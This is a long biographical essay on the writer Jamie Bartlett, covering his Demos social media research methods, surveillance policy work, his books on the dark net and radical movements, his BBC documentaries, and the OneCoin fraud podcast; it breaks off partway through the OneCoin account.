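# Jamie Bartlett: from social media research at Demos to BBC technology broadcasting

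## Early career and social media research at Demos

Jamie Bartlett (born in London in 1979) is a British writer and broadcaster who covers how the internet affects politics, crime and everyday life. He began as a researcher for the aid agency Islamic Relief, then spent about ten years at Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, where he helped found the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM) in 2011 or 2012. He published his first full-length book, *The Dark Net*, in 2014, followed by *Radicals* in 2017 and *The People Vs Tech* in 2018. He also presented the BBC Two series *The Secrets of Silicon Valley* in 2017. In 2019 he co-wrote and presented *The Missing Cryptoqueen*, a BBC podcast about the vanished founder of a fake cryptocurrency, and he turned the podcast into a book in 2022. Another podcast, *Believe in Magic*, followed in 2023. He writes a weekly newsletter, *How to Survive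 the Internet*, and published *How to Talk to AI* in 2026.

### Islamic Relief, Demos and CASM

Bartlett went to a state comprehensive school in Chatham, Kent, and won a scholarship to Oxford. He holds master's degrees from Oxford and the London School of Economics, according to *Jamie Bartlett*, a profile by the speakers' agency NMP Live. He was a research associate at Islamic Relief, where he did fieldwork in Pakistan and Bangladesh, according to *Jamie Bartlett* by his publisher, Penguin Random House.

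His early work at Demos was on extremism. He headed its Violence and Extremism Programme, which researched a range of terrorist and extremist groups, according to HuffPost's *Jamie Bartlett*. Some of these groups were hard to study by ordinary means. The English Defence League (EDL), an anti-Islam street movement, had no joining procedure and no membership list from which pollsters could draw a sample, and much of its activity took place online. The Demos study *Inside the EDL* instead surveyed supporters through Facebook, where they had already identified themselves.

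CASM grew out of the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK think-tank advocates a central hub for police social media intelligence* reported that it joined Demos with the Text Analytics Group at the University of Sussex. Demos supplied the policy questions, and the computer scientists supplied software that could process more text than any team of researchers could read. Carl Miller founded CASM with Bartlett and became its research director. New Statesman's *The Policy Ask with Carl Miller* dates the founding to 2012, while *Carl Miller*, a profile by the defence think tank RUSI, gives 2011.

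Social media research appealed to think tanks partly for practical reasons. Response rates to conventional surveys were falling, and parties often had far more followers on social media than members. People were also arguing about politics publicly and in writing, in greater numbers than any focus group could include.

It is unclear when Bartlett gave up the directorship. The usual year given is 2017, but the *Idler* magazine still called him director on 24 April 2018, when it introduced Bartlett's *Book of the Week* (2018). Demos had posted his farewell, "Reflections on 10 years at Demos", by January 2019. He remained affiliated with Demos for a time as a senior fellow, the title he has in CogX's conference biography, *Jamie Bartlett*.

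### Surveying Facebook followers

Bartlett made his name as a researcher with two methods, the first of which used Facebook's advertising tool. It lets advertisers show an advert only to users who live in a particular country and have declared an interest in a particular page or group. For *The New Face of Digital Populism*, Bartlett, Birdwell and Littler (2011) used the tool over three months in summer 2011 to survey followers of 14 populist parties and street movements in 11 countries, including the Front National in France, the Austrian Freedom Party and the EDL. They received 12,320 responses and kept 10,667 after removing those that were corrupt, incomplete or intentionally misleading.

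A later study, *New Political Actors in Europe* (Bartlett, Froio and colleagues, 2013), examined Italy's Five Star Movement, which the comedian and blogger Beppe Grillo launched in 2009 and organised largely through his blog, social media and local meet-ups. In August 2012 the researchers placed adverts in Italian on the right-hand side of the Facebook page, aimed at the 708,828 residents of Italy who followed one of seven Grillo-related groups. The adverts drew 4,480 clicks, each leading to a SurveyMonkey questionnaire that opened with a statement of purpose and a request for consent. Of the 2,245 people who started the questionnaire, 1,875 finished it. The researchers used 1,865 of the results, or about one for every 380 people in the target population.

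Bartlett and his co-authors then weighted the responses in both studies by age and sex together, to correct for differences between the respondents and the group they were meant to represent. Facebook's advertising tool gave the researchers the age and sex of everyone who followed the pages, and 63 per cent of them were men. If men had made up 80 per cent of the respondents, each man's answers would have counted for about 0.8 of a person and each woman's for about 1.85, so that the totals matched the known split.

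Weighting of this kind cannot correct for anything that Facebook did not record. People who click on a political survey are probably keener, angrier or less busy than those who ignore it, and weighting them by age and sex does not make them typical. Bartlett and his colleagues found that 19 per cent of Grillo's Facebook fans were unemployed, against 7.9 per cent of Italians. That difference may describe the movement, or it may partly reflect who has time for questionnaires. They acknowledged that their results covered only publicly declared supporters in the chosen groups, not the offline movement or all Facebook users who liked Grillo.

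Within that limit, only 2 per cent of the Italian respondents tended to trust parliament and 3 per cent political parties, against 14 and 9 per cent of the public. The internet was trusted by 76 per cent, against 37 per cent of the public, and television by only 4 per cent, against 40. Some 83 per cent were not at all satisfied with Italian democracy. On average they placed themselves at 3.88 on a scale from 1 (furthest left) to 10, yet 13 per cent had voted in 2008 for Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right party. Some 56 per cent saw immigration as more of an opportunity than a problem for Italy, twice the national figure.

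That last answer separates them from the followers in the 2011 study, many of whom supported their parties because they feared that immigration and multiculturalism were destroying national culture. Of those followers, 63 per cent were under 30 and 75 per cent were male. Both groups distrusted institutions. In the 2011 sample, 20 per cent trusted their national government, compared with 43 per cent of Europeans generally. Even in the years after a financial crisis, Bartlett and colleagues found little evidence that economics drove support for the populist parties. Only 2 per cent of the Italian respondents gave economic concerns as their reason for backing Grillo, although more than 60 per cent named the economy as a leading worry.

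The summaries present some of the numbers without enough care. The Italian study contrasts the 9 per cent of Grillo's fans who would never join a boycott with 51 per cent of Italians, but 56 per cent of the fans skipped the question. Among those who answered, about 20 per cent ruled it out, which is still low but much less dramatic. The percentages for respondents' "top two" concerns add up to well over 400, when two choices each could give 200 at most, so people must have ticked more than two. The overall share of formal movement members, 19 per cent, does not fit the breakdown by age (24 per cent of those under 30, 8 per cent of those over) if most fans were over 30, as Facebook's own data indicated.

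In the 2011 study, followers whose main worries included immigration were "109 per cent more likely" than other followers to vote for a populist party. That figure comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model that normally expresses results as odds, so it almost certainly means that the odds doubled. For a person with an even chance of voting for the party, this would be a rise from 50 to about 68 per cent.

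Demos went further beyond the evidence when it publicized the 2011 findings. Its announcement, *Disillusionment with mainstream politics spurs online populist movements across Europe*, warned that support for these groups was "grossly underestimated", but a survey of people who already follow a party cannot show how many other people support it. A disclaimer in the study described it as a preliminary investigation and not a definitive work.

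The Italian study appeared in February 2013, about two weeks before Grillo's movement won more than 25 per cent of the vote in the general election. The result surprised the pollsters, as the Mail & Guardian's *How Italy's Grillo Used Social Media To Win Votes* recounted. The study offered an account of why people were drawn to Grillo, though its survey could not have predicted his movement's share of the vote. It stressed that online organising had worked because it fed rallies and local meetings rather than replacing them, and told mainstream parties to learn from this. Bartlett's alarm about data and elections came later. By 2018 his optimism had turned into something approaching "mild panic", in words that Yiannis Baboulias quoted in the *Spectator*.

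### Sorting tweets by machine

The second method uses public tweets instead of asking people questions. Researchers choose keywords and collect the tweets that contain them. People then read a sample of these tweets and label each one, for instance as hateful or not hateful. Software called a classifier learns which words and combinations of words tend to go with each label, then sorts the remaining tweets, which are far too many to read, into the same categories. The researchers test the classifier by comparing its decisions with human labels on tweets that were not used to train it.

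CASM applied this to racist language in *Anti-Social Media*, which Bartlett wrote with Jeremy Reffin and Demos published on 7 February 2014. The study collected 126,975 tweets using racial, religious and ethnic slurs as keywords, according to Demos (2014). It aimed to find out how, and how often, people used such words on Twitter, and to test whether machine learning could identify and classify the uses accurately. In the summary, Bartlett and Reffin describe the work as research on word use and meaning, not on hate speech as such, because a slur is not always an act of hatred.

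The main finding, as Bartlett described it, was that people used a lot of racial slurs on Twitter, but the overwhelming majority of uses were not obviously prejudicial or hateful. A member of a minority may use a slur for their own group among friends. Someone else may repeat an insult to complain about it, and some slurs also have an innocent meaning. Counting every keyword match as hate speech would therefore have greatly overstated how common it was.

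A classifier can reduce this error but it also makes errors of its own, and these come in two kinds. It can miss a hateful tweet, or flag a harmless one. Researchers therefore report two measures: recall, the share of truly hateful tweets that the software finds, and precision, the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful. The two can be far apart when the thing sought is rare. Imagine 1,000 tweets containing slurs, of which 100 are hateful, and a classifier that catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in ten of the others. It will flag 80 hateful tweets and 90 harmless ones. Recall is 80 per cent, which sounds respectable, but precision is 47 per cent and more than half of the accusations are false. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

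More training examples help only up to a point, because the information needed to classify a tweet is often missing from its text. The same remark can be a joke between friends or a threat to a stranger, depending on who is speaking to whom and what came before. "Context is king, and often it's more or less lost on Twitter," Bartlett said when the study came out. Human readers also lack this context, and when they disagree about a tweet, there is no correct answer to compare with the software's classification.

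Twitter's users were never a cross-section of the public, and because the method measures tweets rather than people, one person who posts a hundred times counts as much as a hundred people who post once. It also misses abuse that avoids the listed words. But the tweets record what people wrote unprompted, with no interviewer to impress, which a questionnaire cannot do. The method is much better suited to studying how people on Twitter talk than what a country thinks. Bartlett met the radicals he later portrayed, which neither tweet collection nor questionnaires required.

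### Social media and the intelligence services

Like think tank researchers, the police and the intelligence services could gather tweets in bulk. Bartlett examined whether they should do so in a paper with Miller and Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *#Intelligence*, Omand, Bartlett and Miller (2012) argued that social media should become a permanent part of intelligence work, but only on a legal basis that the government had publicly argued for, with clarity about what the agencies collect, how they store it, what they use it for and who holds them to account. They set out six ethical principles to guide agencies in the meantime. In the longer term, they wanted major changes to the law, including a review of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the main British surveillance statute, which predates Facebook and Twitter.

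The argument for collecting data from social media was that the state has a duty to protect its citizens and cannot ignore the places where they now communicate. But it was unclear what counted as private there, which was the reason given for new rules. Miller pointed out in Prospect's *Surveillance needs a status update* that in 2010 a California court had excused a defendant from handing over "private" Facebook and Myspace messages, while a New York court had decided the opposite. Bartlett argued from consent, saying in the Demos press release (2012) that security work "rests on public acceptability and understanding", so an agency that went ahead without clear rules would risk losing the support it needed.

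The paper came out on 24 April 2012, during a row over government plans for wider internet surveillance. Miller complained that privacy campaigners and Home Office officials had lined up on opposite sides and that reasonable debate had been lost early on. The technology chapter of a later British review of surveillance traces the term SOCMINT, short for social media intelligence, to the paper's three authors.

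CASM developed the scheme for the police in a paper of March 2013. It divided social media intelligence into four categories: open, directed covert surveillance, covert human intelligence, and interception or intrusive covert surveillance. The open category covers material for which a user has no expectation of privacy. Bartlett and his co-authors wanted limits even there, and Demos (2013) insisted that a post's presence on social media "does not make it a free for all". Their concern is understandable, since a person who writes one public message for friends has hardly agreed to let the police compile ten years of them. CASM's own research gives a second reason for caution. Because the context of a tweet is so often lost, an officer or a program looking for signs of danger will misread some people, and such errors do far more harm in policing than in think tank research.

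The argument changed in June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency and GCHQ were collecting communications data on an enormous scale. Bartlett responded with a short ebook, *Orwell versus the Terrorists* (Bartlett, 2015), and related essays. He did not conclude that the agencies should be dismantled or accept that privacy was finished. In *Under the radar*, published in Eurozine, he returned to the "crypto-wars" of the 1990s, when programmers on the cypherpunks mailing list worked out many of the techniques that people now use to avoid surveillance, and Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, free to everyone.

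Bartlett thought that the Snowden affair had started a new round of the same contest, and that the users were gaining as censorship became harder and privacy easier. This would benefit journalists and human rights activists, but also criminals and terrorists.

From this he concluded that society still needed strong intelligence agencies, but that they would have to win public support by becoming more open, just when their instinct was to close up. Neither camp much liked this conclusion. *Time to democratise intelligence* (2017), an extract from the ebook, takes the idea furthest by proposing that ordinary people oversee the security services. However, outsiders can judge secret work only if they see the secrets, and each additional person who sees them is a risk. Bartlett in effect replied that the existing arrangement was also a risk, because public trust had already gone.

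Bartlett became more sympathetic to encryption. In *Encryption is for everyone, not just extremists*, an article for Index on Censorship, he admitted that he had long written about the subject from a British point of view, in a country where the police generally need a warrant and do not round people up for speaking their minds. From that point of view, the debate starts with terrorists and drug dealers.

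## Reporting on online subcultures and radical movements: The Dark Net and Radicals

For *The Dark Net* (2014), Bartlett joined online communities instead of collecting their posts, and met some of the members in person. He also dealt with at least one drug dealer by encrypted message during his research. His approach was in a way a return to older habits. From 2007 he had spent two and a half years following Islamist extremists around Europe and North America. By 2010, when that work ended, every new movement he came across was increasingly active online. He would often interview someone online, then meet them in person and feel that he had spoken to two people.

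Neither a questionnaire nor a classifier can pick up that difference. A reporter who spends time with someone can ask what a post meant, watch how that person behaves offline, and learn things nobody would have thought to ask about. Bartlett wanted to know whether anonymity and connectivity free the darker sides of human nature, and if so how. The psychologist John Suler had already suggested part of an answer, the "online disinhibition effect", in which people behind a screen feel that ordinary social rules do not apply to them.

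### Inside the dark net

Strictly defined, the dark net consists of sites that people can reach only through anonymising software such as Tor, which encrypts a user's traffic and relays it through several computers to hide its origin. Bartlett used the term more loosely for any part of the internet where people act anonymously and outside society's norms, and some of his subjects were most active on Facebook.

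Bartlett got into these groups more easily than he had expected. He became the moderator of a trolling group, spent weeks on forums about self-harm and suicide, and visited a squat in Barcelona and several run-down working men's clubs. In a radio interview, Michigan Public's *Infiltrating 'The Dark Net,' Where Criminals, Trolls And Extremists Reign* (2015), he said that people in these circles wanted to give their side of the story, and that once they trusted him he could not stop them talking.

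The chapter on trolls opens with what users of the image board 4chan call a "life ruin". In 2013 they traced a young woman who had posted intimate pictures of herself, then sent the pictures to her family and friends. Bartlett explained in the interview, however, that many trolls regard trolling as an art form and resent the use of the word for plain bullying. They think that free speech depends on people being offensive enough to keep everyone thick-skinned.

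In one of the clubs, Bartlett met Paul, a white nationalist who was good company until the conversation reached politics. Chatfield writes in *The Dark Net*, an essay on the book, that Paul had risen through the English Defence League's Facebook pages and become, in effect, a one-man political party. Paul told Bartlett that the hatred was "seeping into my blood", yet he still craved the attention. The Demos survey of EDL supporters could have included him, but it would probably have missed this ambivalence.

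Near Barcelona, Bartlett visited crypto-anarchists, who believe that encryption and digital money can put people beyond the reach of governments. They were building a payment system on Bitcoin to bypass the banks. The same thinking also produced the Assassination Market, a site that took anonymous bets on when named public figures would die and so offered a reward for killing them. Bartlett found at least half a dozen names there but no sign that anyone had acted. He still thought the site's existence was significant.

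He also watched three women perform on webcam for a paying audience. In *Book Review*, written for the London School of Economics (LSE), Hargreaves quoted Bartlett's description of one of them, Vex, as a "motivated, self starting entrepreneur" at a time of high youth unemployment. The book ends with an argument between transhumanists, who want to extend human life and abilities through technology, and anarcho-primitivists, who think technology takes people away from their natural state.

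### Trust between anonymous strangers

In a 2015 TED talk in London, *How the mysterious dark net is going mainstream*, Bartlett explained why people who sell drugs online seldom take a buyer's money and send nothing, even though they use false names and cannot be sued. The talk has had more than 5.7 million views on TED's website.

Customer reviews matter more than the encryption. Sellers use pseudonyms but keep the same one, because buyers rate each purchase and later buyers read the ratings. Buyers can easily switch sellers, so a bad reputation loses a dealer future sales. Sellers therefore compete on price, quality and politeness. When Bartlett asked one seller whether he could start with a single gram of cannabis, the seller politely praised his caution. The sites later added a second safeguard against dealers who disappeared with the money. A third party holds the payment until at least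 two of the buyer, the seller and the site administrator approve its release.

Reputation discourages cheating only while a dealer expects to go on trading. In an invented example, a dealer makes £1,000 a week, plans to continue for a year and holds £5,000 for orders not yet sent. The dealer would gain £5,000 by cheating but lose about £50,000 in future earnings. If the same dealer plans to stop in a month, the loss is only about £4,000, so cheating is profitable. Having a third party hold the payments helps because it removes most of the £5,000 gain.

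Bartlett looked at 120,000 reviews left on one site over three months and found that 95 per cent gave five out of five. This fits his account of satisfied customers, but there are other possible explanations. Mortimer (2014), in *Unreview! The Dark Net by Jamie Bartlett*, a sceptical report of one of his talks, asked why drug dealers would not rig their reviews when sellers on Amazon do. Dealers with poor ratings may also give up or start again under a new name. Buyers can judge whether a parcel arrived, but few can test the contents, so Bartlett went too far in calling the ratings a reasonably good guarantee of purity.

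Bartlett thought it was bad that online drug markets make more drugs available to more people, but the markets also spare buyers the risks of a street deal. The Conversation's *Fair trade cocaine and conflict-free opium* cites another benefit, that online dealers cannot use violence against their competitors.

The markets were also smaller than the talk suggested. Bartlett said that one closed site had turned over a billion dollars. IDPC's *Shedding light on the dark web* (2016) put the turnover of online drug markets at $15–17 million in 2012 and $150–180 million in 2015. These figures are too low for a site that closed around the end of 2013 to have turned over a billion. The billion-dollar figure probably comes from valuing early sales at Bitcoin's much higher later price. Online markets accounted for only a small share of illicit drug sales, though they were growing fast.

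The markets led Bartlett to predict that fairly soon every social media company, every major news outlet and most of his audience would be using the dark net. Facebook had opened a dark net site, and the musician Aphex Twin had released an album on one. Bartlett was right about the demand for privacy but mostly wrong about how people would get it, because encryption reached the general public through ordinary messaging apps and few people use Tor.

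### Forums that comfort and endanger their members

Bartlett found forums about self-harm, suicide and anorexia harder to judge. Members can talk without shame to people who have felt the same, at any hour and with no waiting list. But the people who understand them best may also treat the illness as normal, and pro-anorexia communities present anorexia as a way of life.

Bartlett concluded that such forums were "filling a gap in health provision". In Hargreaves's summary of the argument, suicide forums may well prevent more deaths than they encourage, and it is better for mainstream services to reach people through pro-anorexia sites than to shut the sites down. Bartlett noted in support that British suicide rates had continued to fall during the internet's first quarter-century. This is weak evidence, because many things affect a national rate, and it could fall even while particular forums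 were contributing to deaths. Bartlett also described one of the worst cases, in which a 19-year-old Canadian killed herself in 2008 after entering an online suicide pact with someone she believed was another young woman. The person was a middle-aged man, whom a court later convicted.

Later evidence suggests that each forum's rules matter more than the forum format itself. Lerman, in *How Social Media Pushes Vulnerable Teens Toward Eating Disorders*, compared discussions of dieting and eating disorders on Twitter and TikTok. On TikTok, which moderated more strictly, even hashtags that seemed designed to evade the rules led mostly to material about recovery. On Twitter, users who glorified anorexia formed a dense cluster and mostly repeated one another. An extreme case is a forum with more than 40,000 members that the British regulator Ofcom began investigating in 2025. Stock (2025) reported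 official links between the forum and 50 deaths in the UK, and found members affirming one another's wish to die.

Bartlett's defence therefore applies to moderated groups in which people help each other through a crisis, but not to a forum like the one Stock visited. For groups between these two, few researchers have followed members for long enough to measure the balance of help and harm.

### Portraying without judging

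In his author's note, Bartlett promised to set his own views aside. Yan (2014) reported in *Pause before you judge the Dark Net* that he told an audience at the LSE, "I'm not trying to judge." He admitted in the book's conclusion that he had planned an exposé full of clear moral declarations, but that the people he met were more pleasant and interesting than he had imagined.

Many reviewers liked this restraint. The Independent's review of *The Dark Net* called Bartlett an expert guide who "shines an invaluable light" on a closed world. Chatfield admired the book as a meticulous account that told the human stories behind tabloid bogeymen, although his essay first appeared in Demos's own journal.

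Hargreaves found the book informative but objected to its conclusion that the dark net is "nothing more than a mirror of society". He called this a cliché that aggressive journalists once used to disown responsibility for their work. He also thought readers could not tell whether the far-right activist's good manners in person were supposed to excuse the abuse he posted. PopMatters' *'The Dark Net' Peers Beyond the Headlines About the Hidden Web* gave the book six out of ten. The reviewer complained that it left out economics and barely discussed gender, even though most victims of trolling are women, and added that Paul was friendly partly because Bartlett is white.

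Bartlett ended the book with a political judgement, recommending that society learn from these sites instead of spending its energy on censoring, regulating and closing them. He also wrote that he had found as many constructive subcultures as destructive ones, but The Independent saw "scant evidence" of the constructive ones in the book.

Bartlett's pleasant surprise also has a simpler explanation, which is that people who agree to meet a writer are likely to be the more sociable and confident members of a group. The book leaves out those who refused. Their absence matters more for judging what trolls are generally like than for showing how one troll thinks. Readers also have to take a good deal on trust, because Bartlett changed names and details to protect people and, in one chapter, combined several people into one character.

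Uneven attention creates a similar bias. In his talk, Bartlett praised the far right's online organising and cited a march of thousands that EDL supporters had arranged through a Facebook group. Mortimer replied that Labour also uses Facebook to put dozens or hundreds of volunteers on the streets every Saturday, but that nobody writes about them.

### Radicals as a guide to politics

For his next book, *Radicals* (2017), published in the US as *Radicals Chasing Utopia*, Bartlett spent two years with groups that wanted to remake society. He thought the Overton window, the range of policies that most of the public accepts as respectable, had barely moved for decades but was now widening, because trust in established parties had fallen and voters were starting to listen to people whose ideas fell outside it. He therefore expected the fringe to offer an early view of future politics. He gave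 the example of John Stuart Mill, whose proposal to let women vote was mocked in Parliament in 1867, 61 years before British women won equal voting rights in 1928.

"Today's radicals often become tomorrow's mainstream," Bartlett wrote. History does not support "often", because people remember John Stuart Mill and forget the radicals of 1867 whose ideas failed, and a success rate has to include both. Bartlett accepted that few, if any, of his subjects would one day rank with Mill, and he did not claim that his selection was representative. He kept to Western democracies and left out movements based on race, gender or sexuality because he doubted that he could do them justice.

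The longest journey Bartlett recounts is with Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president in 2016 for the newly founded Transhumanist Party. Istvan had bought a 1978 motorhome for $10,000, made it look like a coffin and named it the Immortality Bus. He promised to end ageing and death within a generation by shifting military spending to science. He also wanted legal rights for robots and artificial intelligence, and an end to individual taxes, because he expected robots to take most jobs within twenty years.

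The stunt was based on an argument that Istvan called the transhumanist's wager. Pascal had argued that a rational person should believe in God, because belief requires little sacrifice and might win eternal life. Istvan argued that anyone who loves life should devote every effort to preserving and extending it. His wager demands far more than the few inconveniences Pascal asked for, because it would take up every waking moment, and having more of those moments to use is most of the reason to live longer.

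Bartlett joined the bus in September 2015. Its first stop was a garage in the Californian desert where about 25 "grinders", people who experiment on their own bodies, had gathered. One of them put a microchip in Istvan's hand, but it did not work with his phone. Few of the grinders had heard of him and none said they would vote for him. They were tired of transhumanists who talked about immortality and produced nothing, though an outsider would probably have put the two groups in the same category. Beer (2017), in *Book Review*, praised Bartlett for drawing out such tensions.

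Istvan was due to speak at a technology conference in Las Vegas that expected 40,000 people, but only thirty came to his room, which could hold 200. After he advertised himself on Twitter as an atheist and a supporter of gay rights, about eighty more turned up. He told them there was a very good chance that humanity would overcome death within 15 to 25 years. Bartlett found the research exciting but wrote that the science was "not almost there", and called transhumanism the perfect religion for a selfish age.

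On this first leg the bus carried three or four journalists and film-makers and one campaign volunteer. Istvan had invited as many reporters as he could and placed no restrictions on them. Fight Aging!'s *The Transhumanist Advocacy of Zoltan Istvan* (2017), by a fellow transhumanist, described the campaign's aim as getting a message out through the media rather than winning. Bartlett's presence was therefore part of the campaign he was describing. He still reported the oil leaks and empty chairs, but Istvan was the movement's keenest publicist, not a typical member.

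Reason's *There's No Harm in Fantasizing About a Better Future* found Bartlett's portrait of Istvan as a candidate fair, but not his verdict on transhumanism. Bartlett accused Istvan of ignoring present problems, although Istvan's platform called for abolishing nuclear weapons. He also treated AI in medicine only as a threat to doctors' jobs, without mentioning that it might reduce misdiagnosis.

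By contrast, activists in Pegida UK, an anti-Islam group, feared change and did not see technology as the answer to it. Bartlett marched and went to pubs with anti-immigration activists in several countries. Publishers Weekly's *Radicals Chasing Utopia* called the British group's dealings, as he portrayed them, "shambolic". Yet hostility to immigration was already a force in national politics, far beyond anything Pegida UK could organise. Istvan's subjects also spread without him. By 2017, as Lifeboat Foundation's *Rethinking Radical Thoughts* observed, it was hard to open a newspaper without reading about AI and the economy, but technology companies had done far more than the Immortality Bus to bring that about.

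Neither case shows a fringe group moving its ideas into the mainstream. Beer otherwise enjoyed the book but was left wondering how radical ideas take hold and who has the authority to make them visible.

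## BBC documentaries and podcasts, and The Missing Cryptoqueen

In 2017, the year *Radicals* came out, Bartlett turned from the political fringe to some of the world's richest companies. His two-part BBC Two series, shown that August, compared what technology executives promised with how their products affected people's lives. He still travelled and met people, but many of his interviewees were now executives and campaign staff with something to promote.

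### Secrets of Silicon Valley

The first episode, *The Disruptors*, argued that technology companies break up existing industries in the name of progress and leave other people to deal with the consequences. At Uber's offices in San Francisco, Bartlett heard that the company was improving cities. In Hyderabad he found that falling earnings had driven some Uber drivers to suicide, according to the programme notes for the BBC's *Secrets of Silicon Valley* (2017). He also interviewed Airbnb's head of global policy and a campaigner for sustainable tourism in Barcelona, where Airbnb was much less popular than its executives believed.

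The rest of the episode was about automation. Bartlett rode more than a hundred miles in a self-driving lorry, at a time when the US had 3.5 million truck drivers. Jeremy Howard, whose company Enlitic was training software to find cancer in scans, warned him that an economic shock would come sooner than people realised. The episode ended on a remote island with Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook executive who had bought a gun because he feared social breakdown. The lorry's maker, Starsky Robotics, closed in 2020, when most American truck drivers were still driving.

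In the second episode, *The Persuasion Machine*, Bartlett asked whether companies whose leaders disliked Donald Trump had helped to elect him. He began with Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US law under which websites do not count as the publishers of what their users post. It let companies such as Facebook host almost anything, collect data about their users and sell advertisers the chance to target them. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, then explained how an algorithm could predict a person's personality and political views from many small clues, such as their Facebook likes. A campaign could use the predictions to send different people different messages.

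Bartlett's main interviews were with two people who had worked on Trump's campaign. Storm (2017) quoted both at length in *Secrets of Silicon Valley*, a detailed summary of the episode. Theresa Hong, the campaign's digital content director, said that staff from Facebook, YouTube and Google had worked alongside her team as "hands-on partners". The campaign spent about $85 million on Facebook, and Hong said it would not have won without the platform. Alexander Nix ran Cambridge Analytica, which used data on around 220 million Americans to identify likely voters and donors. He told Bartlett he could not see why anyone found this creepy, and said it was inevitable whether people liked it or not.

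Hong could reliably say who had worked with the campaign, but she could not know how people would have voted without the adverts. Her account is also much better evidence for the importance of Facebook advertising than for that of personality profiling, which Nix had a commercial interest in promoting. Storm quoted a New York Times report in which a dozen Republican consultants and former Trump aides, as well as people from Cambridge Analytica itself, said its powers were exaggerated. The interview was still well timed, because in March 2018, seven months after the broadcast, newspapers revealed that the firm had used data from millions of Facebook profiles without their owners' consent. Bartlett presented his conclusions about micro-targeting and democracy in his next book.

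The episode also looked at false news. Jeff Hancock, another Stanford psychologist, described an experiment in which Facebook secretly changed the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users. Those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more cheerfully, and those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly less cheerfully. The reported effects were at most about one word in a thousand, which is a weak basis for explaining how lies spread. Simon Hegelich, a political scientist in Munich, had found that just 25 Facebook accounts had each liked more than 30,000 comments in six months, or over 160 a day, in a debate about refugees. He could not tell whether people or software ran them.

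Reactions online were favourable. *Silicon Valley's Grandiose Claims Finally Get Prime-time Grilling* (2017), a blog review of the first episode, called Bartlett's questions insightful and often challenging. UnBias' *algorithms and the persuasion machine* (2017), a response from a university research project, accepted that targeting seemed powerful enough to influence national elections, although the episode it discussed had less evidence for this than for any of its other claims.

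### How OneCoin worked

*The Missing Cryptoqueen*, which Bartlett wrote with the producer Georgia Catt, was about Ruja Ignatova and her company, OneCoin. The podcast ran for eight episodes between September and November 2019 and had more than three million listeners, according to Refinery29's *It's A Killing Eve-Type Relationship*. Ignatova, a Bulgarian-born businesswoman with a doctorate who had worked at the consultancy McKinsey, launched OneCoin in 2014. In June 2016 she told thousands of people at Wembley Arena that within two years nobody would talk about Bitcoin any more. She sold a currency that her company controlled completely, using much of the language of the Bitcoin enthusiasts Bartlett had met near Barcelona, who wanted money that nobody controlled.

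In *Cryptoqueen*, a long article for BBC News, Bartlett explained how the scheme worked. New members paid between €140 and €118,000 for a package of tokens, which "generated" coins in their online accounts. The company decided what each coin was worth and displayed the rising value on its website.

Members could also earn commission on packages they sold, plus a cut of sales by their recruits and their recruits' recruits. Legal businesses use this system, called multi-level marketing, to sell products such as vitamins. It becomes an illegal pyramid scheme when there is nothing of value to sell and the money comes from recruitment. Bartlett calculated that if everyone recruited two others, 25 rounds would bring in the whole population of the UK. The last to join, about half the total, would have nobody left to recruit.

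Ignatova saved time by winning over people who already had large sales networks. Igor Alberts, a Dutch multi-level marketer, came back from a OneCoin event in Dubai in 2015 and told everyone below him to drop what they were selling. He and his wife eventually made more than €2 million a month. They received 60 per cent of it in cash and the rest in OneCoin, which the company could create for nothing, and they spent some of the cash on more OneCoin. Jen McAdam, an investor from Glasgow, earned only €3,000 in commission, with the same split between cash and OneCoin.

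A genuine cryptocurrency normally relies on a blockchain, a record of transactions that is copied across many users' computers so that no single person can secretly alter it. OneCoin used an ordinary database that its manager could change at will. Banks also keep balances in databases, but their customers can withdraw the money and regulators check that it is there, protections that OneCoin's members did not have.

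A hypothetical example shows why members could not cash out their balances. Ten people each pay €1,000 for 100 coins, which the company prices at €10 each. Of the €10,000, the company pays €3,000 in commission and the founders take €5,000, leaving €2,000. An employee then changes the price to €100. Each member now sees a balance of €10,000 on the screen, and the ten balances total €100,000. The company still has only €2,000, so it cannot pay even one member in full. To pay all ten, it would need another €98,000, or 98 new members at €1,000 each, and those members would expect the same return.

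Bitcoin's price comes from sales between people who are free to trade, though it can also collapse. OneCoin repeatedly promised and postponed an exchange where members could sell their coins. McAdam put in €10,000 from money left to her by her father, a miner, and watched her balance pass £100,000. Her friends and family put in another €250,000.

### Victims, insiders and the search for Ignatova

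Bartlett and Catt started planning the podcast in late 2018. Others had already called OneCoin a fraud. In October 2016 a recruiter had offered Bjorn Bjercke, a blockchain specialist, about £250,000 a year to build the blockchain the company lacked. He turned the job down and began speaking publicly about it. Timothy Curry, a Bitcoin enthusiast, then put him in touch with McAdam. In April 2017 she asked the leaders of her OneCoin group about the blockchain, and one admitted in a voicemail that it was "a SQL server with a database". US prosecutors charged Ignatova with fraud and money laundering about six months before the first episode came out.

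The podcast added an account of who had lost money and why so few of them spoke up. Documents leaked to the BBC showed that British people had spent almost €30 million on OneCoin in the first half of 2016, and that a year later sales were falling in Europe but rising in Africa, the Middle East and the Indian subcontinent. Bartlett and Catt went to Uganda, where a nurse named Prudence said a senior promoter had told her to visit farmers at harvest time, when they had cash.

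One of her recruits, Daniel Lienhardt, had sold three of his family's goats to help pay for a starter package. He later persuaded his mother to invest about £3,000 that the family had saved for a maize store. When Bartlett and Catt visited his mother, they learned that he had never told her the money was gone. When the two foreigners arrived, she thought she might get it back. Bartlett did not want to be the one to tell her, so they said only that they were investigating because many people were not getting their money.

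The scene helps to explain how OneCoin survived so much bad publicity. Members had recruited their friends and relatives, so admitting that OneCoin was a fraud meant admitting what they had done to those people. Group leaders also taught members to dismiss critics as "haters" and to ignore Google. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, compared OneCoin to cults whose members believe more strongly after a prophecy fails. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made matters worse by publishing a warning about OneCoin in September 2016 and removing it less than a year later. Promoters presented the removal as official approval.

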